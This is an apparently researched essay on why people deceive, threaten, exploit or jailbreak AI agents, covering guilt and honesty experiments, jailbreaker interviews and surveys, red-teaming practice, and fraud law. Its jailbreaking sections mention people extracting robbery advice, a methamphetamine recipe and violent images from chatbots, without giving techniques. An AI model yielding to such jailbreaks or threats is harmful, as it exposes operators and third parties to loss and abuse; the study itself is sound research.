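
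The claim in the paper's abstract that the exploitation of artificial agents is "absent" in Japan is too strong. If Japanese players do treat AI agents slightly worse, by about as much as they did in this study, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the US, but only from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

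The low guilt among Americans, at least, had been found before. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had people play bargaining games against what they believed to be either a human or a computer, and concluded that *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. De Melo and Gratch (2015) had already reported that *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*. People can envy anyone who is better off than they are, but guilt requires someone they have harmed, so people who feel envy but not guilt towards a machine are treating it as a competitor that can't be a victim.

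People tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present, according to a review of more than 90 experiments by the economist Christoph March, cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In the first experiment of de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch's *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, people gave more money to a human than to a computer. But exploiting a partner in a game is not manipulation, because it breaks no rule and involves no lie. A player could do it with a clear conscience and still refuse to deceive a claims chatbot.

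### Expected guilt in shops and restaurants

The game experiments measured guilt afterwards, whereas *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured anticipatory guilt in three studies about billing errors in the customer's favour.

In the first study, 128 people imagined a restaurant bill that was too low. Some read that a waitress had brought it, and others that an AI system had produced it. On a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning less willingness to take advantage of the mistake, the average was 5.00 with the waitress and 4.12 with the AI. Expected guilt about keeping quiet averaged 5.50 and 4.70, respectively. These effects are modest, with the source of the bill accounting for about 4% of the variation in each measure.

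In the second study, 303 people imagined getting home from a shop and finding that an item priced at $16.90 had cost them $1.69. They were most willing to report the error after a human cashier had served them (5.60), less willing after an AI checkout (5.03) and least willing after an ordinary self-checkout machine (4.48). Expected guilt followed the same order (5.52, 5.10 and 4.83).

Giroux and colleagues then tested whether guilt explained the differences in willingness to report an error. The mediation analysis supported this explanation when they compared the human cashier with either machine, but not when they compared the two machines, because guilt did not differ significantly between them. People were still clearly less willing to report an error to the self-checkout than to the AI, so something besides guilt must have been involved. For instance, customers at a self-checkout do the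 cashier's work themselves and may feel that the shop owes them something.

The study also found no significant difference in empathy towards the human cashier, the AI and the self-checkout. If guilt falls because people think a machine can't suffer, they might be expected to feel more empathy for the cashier, so perceived mindlessness doesn't easily explain this result. There was also no significant difference in how likely people thought the shop was to discover the error, which counts against fear of being caught as the explanation.

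People may feel guiltier with a human for a simpler reason. A waitress who undercharges a table might have to pay the difference or get into trouble with her manager, and an AI system won't. Customers who feel worse about the waitress may be thinking about her wages rather than whether machines have minds. If so, they are right that replacing her removed a possible victim, although the restaurant still loses the money. Researchers could test this by telling participants that staff never have to pay for mistakes or get into trouble for them. If the difference in guilt disappeared, beliefs about AI would explain little of it.

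The third study measured beliefs about AI more directly. Before reading about the AI checkout, 147 people rated AI in general on a scale from "very similar to machine" to "very similar to human". Those who rated it closer to human expected more guilt and were more willing to report the error, but these ratings accounted for less than 5% of the variation in either. The scale doesn't separate seeing AI as able to feel from seeing it as intelligent, and an AI that seems human may also seem able to disapprove. The first study had a similar problem. Giroux and colleagues measured how human the agent seemed with words such as "mindful" and "thinking", and participants rated the waitress only 4.09 out of 7, perhaps because she had just made a careless mistake.

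Keeping quiet about an error is also milder than deceiving a system. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied behaviour closer to manipulation in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*. Across four studies, they found that people were more likely to behave unethically towards AI systems and robots than towards human agents, and that lower anticipatory guilt explained the increase. They ruled out other explanations, namely differences in how warm, competent or good at detecting dishonesty the agents seemed. Human-like features reduced the misconduct.

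*Humanize your AI to reduce fraud*, a summary of this research by the marketing newsletter Science Says, reports that people dealing with an AI were 10.6% more likely to give a false reason for returning goods in order to pay less for shipping, and felt 19.5% less guilty about acting unethically. These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rare lie would still be rare after a 10.6% increase.

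The shop experiments support the games' finding that people feel less guilt towards machines, and also show that people expect to feel less. They don't establish why, since people would also expect less guilt if they had a good excuse or nobody to disapprove of them. To support perceived mindlessness as the explanation, a study would need to measure how much each customer thinks the agent can feel, and show that this predicts guilt better than the customer's excuses or fear of disapproval do.

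### Threats and emotional appeals

Some users threaten a chatbot, or tell it that they will lose their job unless it helps. Expecting it to respond to such pressure seems inconsistent with believing that it feels nothing. A threat normally works by frightening someone, and fear is one of the capacities that Gray and colleagues counted as experience.

The two beliefs can be consistent. A guest who threatens a hotel's booking assistant with a terrible review is relying on the hotel's interest in its reputation. For the threat to work, the assistant only has to be able to take that interest into account. Other users may reason that a language model learned from human writing, in which people often give in to threats, and that it will do the same without feeling anything. In both cases the user attributes some agency to the system but no experience, much as the participants in Ladak and colleagues'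 survey did.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said publicly in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them, and that people feel weird about doing so. Their discomfort might mean that they are less sure that models are mindless than they would say in a survey, or only that they dislike writing violent sentences.

Later in 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the claim in *Prompting Science Report 3*. They added threats or offers of a tip to difficult multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. Neither generally had a significant effect on overall performance. The wording did improve some answers and worsen others, but it was hard to predict which. These were academic questions with right answers, so the results don't show whether pressure can make a model break its rules.

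If threats rarely help, some of the people who make them are probably mistaken about how models work. Others may be acting out of habit or temper, like a driver who swears at a car that won't start. The driver doesn't believe the car is listening and isn't trying to manipulate it. Researchers could help separate calculated threats from angry ones by asking users who had just threatened a chatbot what they expected to happen and whether they thought it could be afraid.

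### Users who think that chatbots feel something

Perceived mindlessness can't explain the conduct of people who believe that chatbots have feelings, and surveys suggest there are quite a few of them. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 1,169 US adults in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, defined as the ability to have positive and negative experiences. Of these, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. In a separate sample that year, people rated the capacity of large language models to have feelings at 31.9 out of 100.

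That is much more feeling than Ladak and colleagues' participants saw in ChatGPT, and differences in how the researchers asked may explain some of the gap. Ladak and colleagues asked about pain and pleasure, and their participants rated AI systems alongside people, animals and rocks, which makes it easier to notice how little a chatbot resembles an animal. Anthis and colleagues asked about "feelings" in general without those comparisons, and someone with no firm opinion might well leave the slider a little below the middle. People asked about AI in general may also imagine something more advanced than the chatbot they use. Ladak and colleagues cite a finding from the same survey project that 10% of respondents believed ChatGPT in particular was sentient.

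Other surveys have reported higher figures. TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* describes a University of Waterloo survey in which two thirds of 300 Americans attributed some degree of consciousness to such systems. That share includes anyone who attributed even slightly more than none. In May 2026, Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* reported that 68% of 1,000 US adults agreed at least somewhat that non-human entities have feelings. The question gave animals, nature and robots together as examples, so someone who believes that animals have feelings but robots don't could agree, and the result is almost no evidence of what people think about chatbots.

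People also express more moral concern for AI than their beliefs about sentience would suggest. In Anthis and colleagues' 2023 surveys, 60.7% agreed that torturing robots or AIs is wrong, and 53.0% supported campaigns against exploiting them. Yet Americans in the Trust game exploited AI agents most of the time. The players were a different group and took part before ChatGPT existed, but they also had to give up 30 points to spare the AI agent, whereas survey respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement. The word "torturing" also suggests a victim who can suffer, so some respondents may have been imagining a robot that feels pain.

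All these figures are compatible with the perceived mindlessness explanation, which only has to cover users who see little or no feeling in a chatbot. The explanation also predicts that users who think a chatbot can feel will be more reluctant to manipulate it. To test this, researchers would have to ask people whether a particular chatbot can feel and then observe how the same people treat it, instead of comparing a survey of one group with the behaviour of another.

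The prediction is more convincing for some kinds of manipulation than for others. A user who suspects that a chatbot has feelings has a reason not to threaten or insult it, but might still overstate the value of a lost suitcase in a claim, since the lie would hardly hurt the chatbot.

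## The view that users misbehave because no one is judging them

A passenger who would inflate a claim to an airline's chatbot but not to a clerk may be worried about being judged rather than about doing harm, since the airline loses the same money either way. The clerk might conclude from the figure that the passenger is a liar. The chatbot might query the figure too, but the passenger may not believe that it can think less of them.

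On this view, people are often honest because they want others to think well of them, even strangers they will never meet again. Economists call this a concern for social image, and use it to explain why many people pass up chances to cheat when nobody could catch them. If customers don't feel judged by an AI system, replacing a clerk with a chatbot removes this restraint without changing their values, and they don't need an excuse to misbehave.

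### A missing judge and a missing victim

A victim has to be able to suffer, while a judge has to be able to understand what someone did and form an opinion of them. A dog can suffer, so decent people don't kick it, but people don't mind cheating at cards in front of it. God is the opposite case. Believers can behave better because they think God is watching, even if they don't think a lie would cause God pain.

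Espartel and colleagues measured perceived social judgment with three questions, including whether people would be "anxious that the service agent might have a bad impression of me". None of the questions mentions harm. They were adapted from research on what customers are willing to disclose to AI agents. Disclosure could help show whether people misbehave because they feel that software can't judge them or because they believe it can't suffer. A patient who drinks too much may understate it to a nurse to avoid disapproval. If people feel that software can't disapprove, the same patient should be more truthful with a chatbot about drinking, but readier to lie to one about the value of a suitcase. The belief that a chatbot can't suffer would not explain the extra truthfulness.

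Being judged is also different from being caught. A clerk can suspect a customer without proof or the power to refuse the claim. An automated audit can recover the money without anyone forming an opinion of the customer.

### Reporting coin tosses to a person or a machine

The best behavioural evidence comes from *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), a Zurich study that asked 468 students to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2), so a student could make up to 20 francs by lying. Some students reported to an experimenter, either in a Skype call without video or by text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Everyone reported in the same words and knew there would be no follow-up questions.

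Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, because an honest person sometimes gets eight wins out of ten. But a large group of honest people should report wins on about half of their tosses, so the group's average shows how much cheating there was. Suppose nobody lies to lose money, and call the reported share of wins *p*. Half of all tosses really were wins, so the remaining *p* − 0.5 were losses reported as wins. Losses make up half of all tosses, so the share of losses that people lied about is (*p* − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2*p* − 1.

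In 2013, students who used the online form reported wins on 62% of their tosses. Out of every 100 tosses, about 50 were real wins and 12 were losses reported as wins. The students therefore lied about 12 of every 50 losses, a cheating rate of 24%. Everyone may have lied about a quarter of their losses, or about a quarter of the students may have lied about all of theirs.

| How students reported | Year | Tosses reported as wins | Cheating rate |
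|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 2013 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| Call to a person | 2014 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Text chat with a person | 2013 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form | 2013 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Online form | 2014 | 61.3% | 22.6% |
| Automated line with a recorded human voice | 2014 | 60.1% | 20.2% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as in a call with a person, and the result was almost the same a year later with new students. Typing instead of speaking made little difference as long as a person was at the other end. The recorded voice hardly reduced cheating. Students cheated significantly more on the automated line than in calls with a person, and the amount was not significantly different from cheating on the form. But a recording that plays the same prompts to everyone is a crude imitation of a person, and a voice assistant that responds to what callers say might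 have more effect.

The experiment rules out the lack of a financial victim as an explanation, because students who cheated took money from the same researchers in every condition, including the form. It doesn't rule out the idea that a lie wrongs the person it is told to, since only the calls and the chat had such a person.

Maréchal and colleagues examined the size of the lies for signs that students cared about their social image. An honest student has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more wins, so such a report looks suspicious. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed eight or more, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were more common than chance would produce, but about equally common with people and machines, so students were apparently willing to lie to a person as long as the lie was believable.

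Students who want to look honest would behave this way, but so would students who feel guiltier about taking more money, because the suspicious reports are also the most profitable. A better test would use a task in which a large lie looks no more suspicious than a small one.

A separate survey provides more direct evidence. Maréchal and colleagues described the experiment to 156 people online and asked them to imagine reporting to a person and to the automated line. Respondents expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when using the automated line, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Almost all of this gap was associated with a weaker sense that another person was present. Respondents also correctly guessed that students would report more wins to the automated line than to a person, but they overestimated the difference (they guessed 7.3 and 5.9, while the true averages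 were about 6.0 and 5.4). However, the respondents had not tossed the coins themselves, and the survey asked about presence and social image but not about guilt, so it can't show whether social image or guilt mattered more.

Fear of being caught seems an unlikely explanation. If it had restrained the students, the more cautious ones should have cheated less, especially when reporting to a person. But students' willingness to take risks did not significantly predict what they reported to either a person or a machine.

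Two earlier studies found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer reports. Maréchal and colleagues object that those studies replaced a person with a machine and speech with text at the same time. But their own comparison between the call and the online form also changed both, and they found a large difference. The objection therefore doesn't explain the earlier results, and the size of the effect may vary a good deal between settings.

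### People who choose the machine

Maréchal and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether dishonest people prefer machines. This time, 380 new students tossed a coin ten times and reported the results on an online form. They then chose whether they would report another ten tosses in a call or on the form if the researchers invited them back.

About half the students (50.5%) chose the call. But those who had reported more wins the first time, and so were more likely to have cheated, tended to choose the form. Each win above five made a student 5.9 percentage points more likely to choose it. The researchers invited only a quarter of the students back, and 88 took part. Those who had chosen the form reported wins on 65.9% of their tosses, and those who had chosen the call on 59.7%. The formula above converts these figures to cheating rates of about 32% and 19%, but the difference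 is uncertain because so few students took part.

Students who picked the form knew that the experimenter would still call them briefly on Skype at the start of the second session, so they avoided only telling a person their results. This fits well with the view that users misbehave because no one is judging them, although some students may have found the form more convenient.

The choice also makes it harder to compare real chatbots with real staff. A company that receives more false claims through its chatbot than through its telephone line can't conclude that the chatbot makes customers dishonest, because dishonest customers may have deliberately chosen the chatbot.

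### When customers know that the agent is an AI

A form differs from a clerk in many ways besides being unable to judge, such as being unable to hold a conversation. A cleaner test would keep the agent the same and change only what customers believe about it. In *The impact of AI identity disclosure on consumer unethical behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared customers who learned that an agent was an AI with customers who did not, using scenarios in fashion retail, restaurants and insurance. According to Espartel and colleagues, who build on this work, perceived social judgment explained the effect of disclosure on unethical behaviour. The effect also depended on how much customers wanted to make a good impression. That desire should matter if customers care about an agent's opinion of them, but there is no obvious reason for it to matter if they care only whether the agent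 can suffer.

*Chatbots in Disguise* provides some evidence against this view. In two laboratory experiments about complaints on a food delivery platform, some participants knew they were dealing with a chatbot, some with an agent based on ChatGPT and some with a human, while a fourth group was not told. Only the fourth group showed significant strategic behaviour. If people misbehave because no one is judging them, the participants who knew they had a chatbot should have behaved strategically too. Perhaps people who don't know what they are dealing with try things out to see how it responds. But strategic behaviour need not be dishonest, since a customer can bargain hard over a cold meal without lying, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

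Machines in shops and restaurants often work beside staff. Deng, Chang and Xia (2026) compared service by humans, by robots and by both together in supermarkets and restaurants. The mediators they examined included social pressure and perceived electronic monitoring, which could have opposing effects. A robot waiter may put less social pressure on a diner than a human waiter does, but its cameras may make the diner feel more closely watched. Joint service is useful for testing the theory because an employee is also there to judge the customer. If social judgment is what matters, customers should behave about as well with a robot and an employee as with an employee alone.

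### Whether a machine can be an audience

People sometimes cheat less when a machine is watching. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), by Marius Protte and Behnud Mir Djawadi, cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than when alone if it signalled awareness of the situation, even when it couldn't intervene. Maréchal and colleagues mention a 2015 experiment by Guy Hoffman and colleagues in which a humanised robot that monitored people reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

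These results seem to conflict with the failure of the recorded voice. The recording may have failed because it asked for results but gave no sign of noticing anything odd about them. People may respond to a machine as a judge when it seems to notice what they are doing, whether or not they would say in a questionnaire that it has opinions. The robot may also have reminded participants of the experimenter who put it there, so that they still felt watched by a person.

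Human-like machines can also restrain people for other reasons. *Reducing deviant consumer behaviour with service robot guardians*, from the Australian university QUT, summarises a study in which people were less inclined to steal when a service robot looked more human, partly because they felt empathy for the robot and partly because they thought they were more likely to be caught. Someone can feel empathy for a robot as a victim, or worry about it as a guard, without believing that it would think badly of a thief, so better behaviour towards a human-like machine doesn't by itself show that people feel judged by it.

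### The people who may read the conversation

A user who feels unobserved may be wrong. Companies can store chatbot conversations, and an employee investigating a claim can read what the customer wrote, often next to the customer's name and bank details. A passenger who lies to a chatbot to avoid facing a clerk may therefore leave a written record of the lie that another clerk can find.

If users don't know this, telling them should restore some of the restraint. But they may already know it and still not feel judged. The Zurich students gave the experimenters their names and email addresses before they started, and a person was involved in every condition, such as to welcome or pay them. Those who used the form still cheated about three times as much as those who called. People seem less restrained by someone who may learn about a lie later than by someone who is listening when they tell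 it, perhaps because they don't have to be there when the later reader forms an opinion.

Espartel and colleagues came closest to testing a warning. They told some participants that a shop audited its discounts weekly and would detect any mistakes, and found that the prospect of detection helped limit the effect of dealing with an AI. But customers may obey an audit notice to avoid being caught and having to pay the money back, rather than because they feel judged. To isolate judgment, researchers could tell one group of customers that an employee will read the conversation but can't identify them or change the outcome, and tell another group nothing. If the first group lied less, the opinion of an unseen reader would be enough to reduce lying. If both groups lied equally, a notice about logs would have to include some consequence to work.

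### Jailbreaking and the wrong kind of audience

All these experiments concern cheating for money, and it is less clear how far the lack of a judge explains jailbreaking. It could explain some private attempts. For example, someone who wants help writing a cruel message to a former partner might be too embarrassed to ask a friend, but find it easier to ask a chatbot and keep pressing when it refuses, even though the message can still hurt the former partner.

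Some people publish their jailbreaks under their own names, or compete to be the first to break a new model. They have an audience and want its approval, so they can't be doing it because no one is judging them. They may expect that audience to admire their skill and see nothing shameful in jailbreaking.

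## The view that most jailbreaking is not wrong at all

People who publish jailbreaks under their own names may see nothing shameful in them, and they may often be right. A novelist who rewords a request for a gory scene after a chatbot refuses it takes nothing from anyone. If most jailbreaking is like this, the other three explanations have little to explain. The novelist has no guilt to excuse and might not mind a friend reading the conversation.

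### What jailbreakers say for themselves

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes early jailbreakers' reasons, based on interviews with 28 people who spent time making language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees included research scientists, artists, students and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

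Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described idly wondering what a model would do and ending up spending an hour or two on it. Another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in public. One wanted people to see that "these things will break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Another wanted developers to know about a weakness that had no fix, because there were applications they shouldn't build until it had one.

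Together, their remarks make a serious argument that a developer's rules are not moral rules, since some protect people from harm while others protect the developer's reputation or don't work as intended. One interviewee agreed that a customer-support model shouldn't say offensive things, but thought this mattered more for commercial reasons than for any deeper one. Getting round such a rule is like early iPhone owners unlocking their phones to change the background picture, although Inie and colleagues note that owners also unlocked them to install pirated software.

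On this view, whether a jailbreak is wrong depends on who it affects. If a private chatbot says something rude, one interviewee said, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" The same person thought it was a real problem when people tricked chatbots on social media into insulting others. Interviewees also named phone scams and automated hacking as real harms. These distinctions show that the interviewees have moral standards, but not that they follow them, since Sykes and Matza's young offenders made distinctions too.

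The jailbreakers also had norms among themselves. They refused credit for other people's ideas and shared their finds on Twitter, Reddit and Discord for others to build on. Only one recalled being criticized for publishing, by someone who feared it would make jailbreaking a new craze.

The choice of interviewees favours this picture. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in public discussions, and someone who jailbreaks models to run scams has little reason to join those discussions or confess to a researcher. The researchers also called the activity "red teaming", meaning attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and included the absence of malice in the definition, so the conclusion that red teamers mean no harm is partly true by definition. One interviewee who had talked about subjugating AI agents later asked the researchers not to attach a name to the remark. The request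 may have been half a joke, but it suggests that even in this group some people worried about how they sounded.

### How many ordinary users do it

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed ordinary users in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, of whom 35.7% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and analysed full answers from 906 of these regular users. Because people may jailbreak a chatbot without calling it that, Grosse and Ebert first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the participant had tried to get the refused answer anyway.

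Most people (483) had never met a refusal. Of the 351 who had, about two thirds had tried to get round it, 114 of them once and 117 several times.

The paper describes these 231 people both as "a fourth" of users and as 28%, apparently because it uses two different totals. They make up 25.5% of all 906 regular users, but 27.7% of the 834 whose answers to the question about refusals appear in the results. Grosse and Ebert don't explain why the other 72 are missing. If these regular users were typical, between 9 and 10% of UK adults had tried to jailbreak a chatbot by mid-2024, not counting those who used one less than once a week.

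Their reasons were almost evenly divided, with 129 people wanting to explore the system's limits, 121 wanting entertainment and 120 wanting specific information. Of these people, 103 gave more than one reason. Two people wrote in their own reasons. One had been writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert ask whether most of these cases would be better described as "exploring a new technology" than as "jailbreaking".

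However, their definition of jailbreaking is very broad. It covers both someone who rewords a misunderstood question and someone who spends an evening trying to extract something dangerous. The three listed reasons were also respectable. A fraudster could truthfully have chosen "specific information", and would have had to volunteer any worse reason.

People's motives for jailbreaking also don't show whether they thought it was acceptable, since someone can do a thing for fun while knowing they shouldn't. Grosse and Ebert asked people why they had done it, and only one respondent volunteered that it wasn't wrong. The survey is therefore good evidence that jailbreaking was common and that people had ordinary motives for it, but weak evidence that they had a clear conscience. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, where a successful jailbreak produces text rather than a refund, so we can't infer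 much from the results about people who lie to a company's claims bot.

### Testers and artists

Professional testers have a stronger claim to be doing nothing wrong, since finding weaknesses is their job. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for testing language models. Fifteen were PhD students. Some wanted to solve a technical problem or fix the weaknesses they found, one was checking models against the European Union's AI Act, and another had started by entering a competition.

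Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw the work as a search through a huge number of possible prompts, and typically measured success by the number of attacks that worked and the range they covered. Someone who thinks this way will see a working jailbreak as a result that needs no excuse. One interviewee was unenthusiastic about rewriting prompts, but only because he thought it contributed little to the technology.

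Several testers had become interested after seeing what ordinary users were doing. One had read Reddit posts in which people shared ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another, who had studied a forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, described users tricking it into hate speech. Testers can learn from those users, but that doesn't mean the users had the same reasons as testers. If someone wanted to read hate speech and happened to expose a weakness, calling it research afterwards would be an excuse.

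Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, compares jailbreaking to art. He uses "artificial stupidity" to mean deliberately acting as though one didn't know what a thing was for. The artist Micheál O'Connell, for instance, uses automatic checkouts in shops to buy nothing and gets a receipt for it. Keturakis thinks jailbreakers treat language models in the same spirit and recover "the right to be an author, to be creative". He also describes people who enjoy defying the default settings as the largest group of jailbreakers, ahead of criminals and security engineers, but gives no figures. He analysed the wording of jailbreaks without interviewing the people who wrote them, so his reading shows that jailbreaks can be creative, but not whether those people thought of them that way.

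### Affection without moral concern

People can be fond of a chatbot and still have no qualms about wiping its memory. The philosopher Tom Roberts explains this by comparing chatbots to characters in novels and films. A reader can grieve for a character and then put the book away without hesitation. According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts thinks users enjoy chatbots as imaginary companions while knowing that "little is at stake, morally speaking".

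Other philosophers have defended versions of the idea. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe how users pretend that a chatbot has a life of its own, including things it might be doing while they are away.

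On this account, as with perceived mindlessness, users see no victim, but it also offers a reason why they can sound as though they do. A user who says "please" and confides in a chatbot may still be pretending, so a company can't assume that its friendliest customers are the least likely to trick its bot. The account might also explain why some jailbreakers don't feel that they are lying. If the conversation is a game, a false statement in it is no more a lie than an actor's line is. Roberts's examples are resetting chatbots and switching them off, so applying his view to jailbreaking extends it.

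The account is a philosophical argument, and it needs evidence about what users think they are doing. It doesn't fit users who sincerely believe that their chatbot has feelings. Pretence can also have real effects. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) grants that the comparison with fiction is illuminating, but argues that it doesn't remove ethical concerns such as users becoming emotionally dependent. Roberts himself says, in the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, that these fictions can blend the real world with the imaginary one. A passenger who tells a claims bot that a suitcase held £800 of belongings can't be only pretending, because they expect real money.

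### People outside the conversation

One objection to this view is that a jailbreak can wrong someone even if it can't wrong the AI. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees noticed a weakness in a website that generated illustrated children's stories. The interviewee didn't attack the site but explained how to do it to others, who did. The site then produced pictures of people being beheaded. The attackers may have found this funny, but other people could see the pictures too.

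The games that interviewees described show how easily a player can overlook this. In one, the goal was to get a model to explain how to raise the dead, and in another, to get a recipe for methamphetamine. Both are the same kind of challenge to the player, but only a working methamphetamine recipe could hurt anyone. Publishing a jailbreak raises a similar problem, since the person who wrote it for fun can't choose who uses it next.

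Curiosity can also do harm at work. Grosse and Ebert give the example of chatbots with access to customer or payroll data. An employee who gets one to reveal a colleague's salary has invaded the colleague's privacy, even if the employee was only curious. Operators can also suffer smaller losses. Someone who gets a bakery's ordering bot to write their essay is spending the bakery's money if the bakery pays for each answer.

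None of this applies to the novelist. But it does mean that the argument from jailbreakers' good intentions works only when jailbreaking affects no one else, and users who think a refusal is mistaken cannot always know whether others will be affected.

### Whether the law allows anyone to lie to a machine

Before 2006, many fraud charges in England and Wales required deception, meaning that somebody had to believe something false. In the 1973 case *Davies v Flackett*, the judges took the view that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, although this might not hold under the Theft Acts, which contained the deception offences.

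The difficulty mattered in practice. Someone who tricked a machine into handing over goods could usually be guilty of theft, which doesn't require deception. But someone who used another person's card details to buy internet access from a website might have committed no offence, because a service isn't property and can't be stolen.

Lawyers disagreed about how firm the rule was. In 2004, in *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison and Another*, two judges considered Germany's request to extradite a man for misusing other people's passwords. They said that the 1973 case did not establish that a machine could not be deceived, and that in any event the man had also deceived people. Yet *The Fraud Act 2006*, an article on the later legislation, cites the same case to show that a machine cannot be deceived.

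Parliament avoided the problem by changing what prosecutors had to prove. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, people commit fraud if they dishonestly make a false representation and intend to gain by it or to cause someone a loss, even if nobody believes them and they don't succeed. Section 2(5) adds that a representation can count as made when someone submits it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine, and call it artificial to treat a false statement differently because only software receives it.

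A passenger who dishonestly claims £800 from an airline's bot can therefore commit fraud by sending the message, even if the bot refuses to pay. Parliament reached this result without having to decide that machines have minds. The law firm Simmons & Simmons writes in *The Fisher Fraud report* that a recent review found the Act broadly fit for purpose.

Saying that lying to a bot seemed all right probably wouldn't help the passenger. The explanatory notes describe an older test, under which defendants were dishonest only if they realised that ordinary people would consider their conduct dishonest. The UK Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2017 in *Ivey v Genting*, a case about a professional gambler who sincerely believed that his way of beating a casino wasn't cheating. Courts still consider what defendants believed about the facts, so a passenger who really thought the suitcase held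 £800 of belongings wouldn't be dishonest. But courts judge the conduct by ordinary people's standards, not the passenger's.

Germany dealt with the same gap in 1986 by adding a separate offence of computer fraud, section 263a, to its Criminal Code. Ordinary fraud under section 263 requires someone to mislead a person. Section 263a covers people who seek an unlawful gain and cause a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, for instance by entering false data. German courts can therefore punish the act without treating the computer as something that holds beliefs.

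Companies that sue for their losses have a harder task than prosecutors. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes a case that Renault brought against Fleetpro, which had ordered 217 cars through a discount scheme for airline pilots and their families. Only three of the orders were for people who qualified. Renault's computer applied the discount because it received the scheme's code. The judge ruled that a fraudulent misrepresentation can be made to a machine acting for the claimant if the machine would have processed the transaction differently with correct information. Renault still lost because it had made a profit on every car.

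Drawing on litigation by SKAT, the Danish tax authority, the law firm Dechert warns in *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) that claimants must prove they relied on the false statement. The airline could probably do this if its bot simply pays whatever a passenger claims up to £1,500, since a truthful claim for £500 would have produced £500. A company would find it harder if its AI agent weighs many things at once and its engineers can't say why it agreed to pay. This may stop the company from recovering its money, but it doesn't make the lie any more acceptable.

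| Rule | What has to happen to the person or machine receiving the lie | Whether anyone has to lose money |
|---|---|---|
| English deception offences before 2006 | Someone has to believe it | Not always, but the liar has to obtain a benefit |
| Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | Nothing beyond receiving it | No, intending a gain or loss is enough |
| German computer fraud, section 263a | It has to influence the result of data processing | Yes |
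| English civil claim for deceit | The claimant, or a machine acting for it, has to rely on it | Yes |

Lying to a chatbot for money can therefore be wrong even if the chatbot has no mind. The law gives much less reason to condemn the jailbreaks that Grosse and Ebert's respondents described. The Fraud Act covers only gains and losses of money or other property, so it doesn't apply to someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a gory scene. Breaking a provider's terms of use isn't fraud in itself, though it may have other consequences, such as losing an account.

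### Telling a reason from an excuse

The novelist and the passenger can both say "it's only a bot", but that is a good answer only for the novelist. When people say they were testing a system or correcting a mistaken refusal, it is harder to tell whether they are giving a reason or an excuse, because such a claim, if insincere, would be moral justification in Bandura's sense.

One sign of sincerity is a willingness to tell the people who would lose out. A tester can report a weakness to the operator, but the passenger can't tell the airline about the extra £300 without losing it. Telling admirers online is much weaker evidence, because they lose nothing. Reluctance to tell friends also proves little, since someone may keep a love scene private out of embarrassment. The disclosure can come afterwards. ICML had to hide its traps from reviewers to catch anyone, but it published what it had done.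 Keturakis draws a similar standard from the ethics of hypnosis, which required the patient's informed consent. He doesn't think that a machine can be owed such consent, but he suggests that jailbreakers should be open about what they do and mindful of the community's safety.

Another sign is whether the person would accept the same treatment. Someone who runs an online shop might be grateful to a stranger who reported that its bot gave away discounts, but furious with one who used the bot to get free goods. If they would exploit another shop's bot in that way, their reason is probably an excuse. This test works badly for people who think everyone is fair game, because they may sincerely accept being cheated as part of life. The shop they exploit would still lose money.

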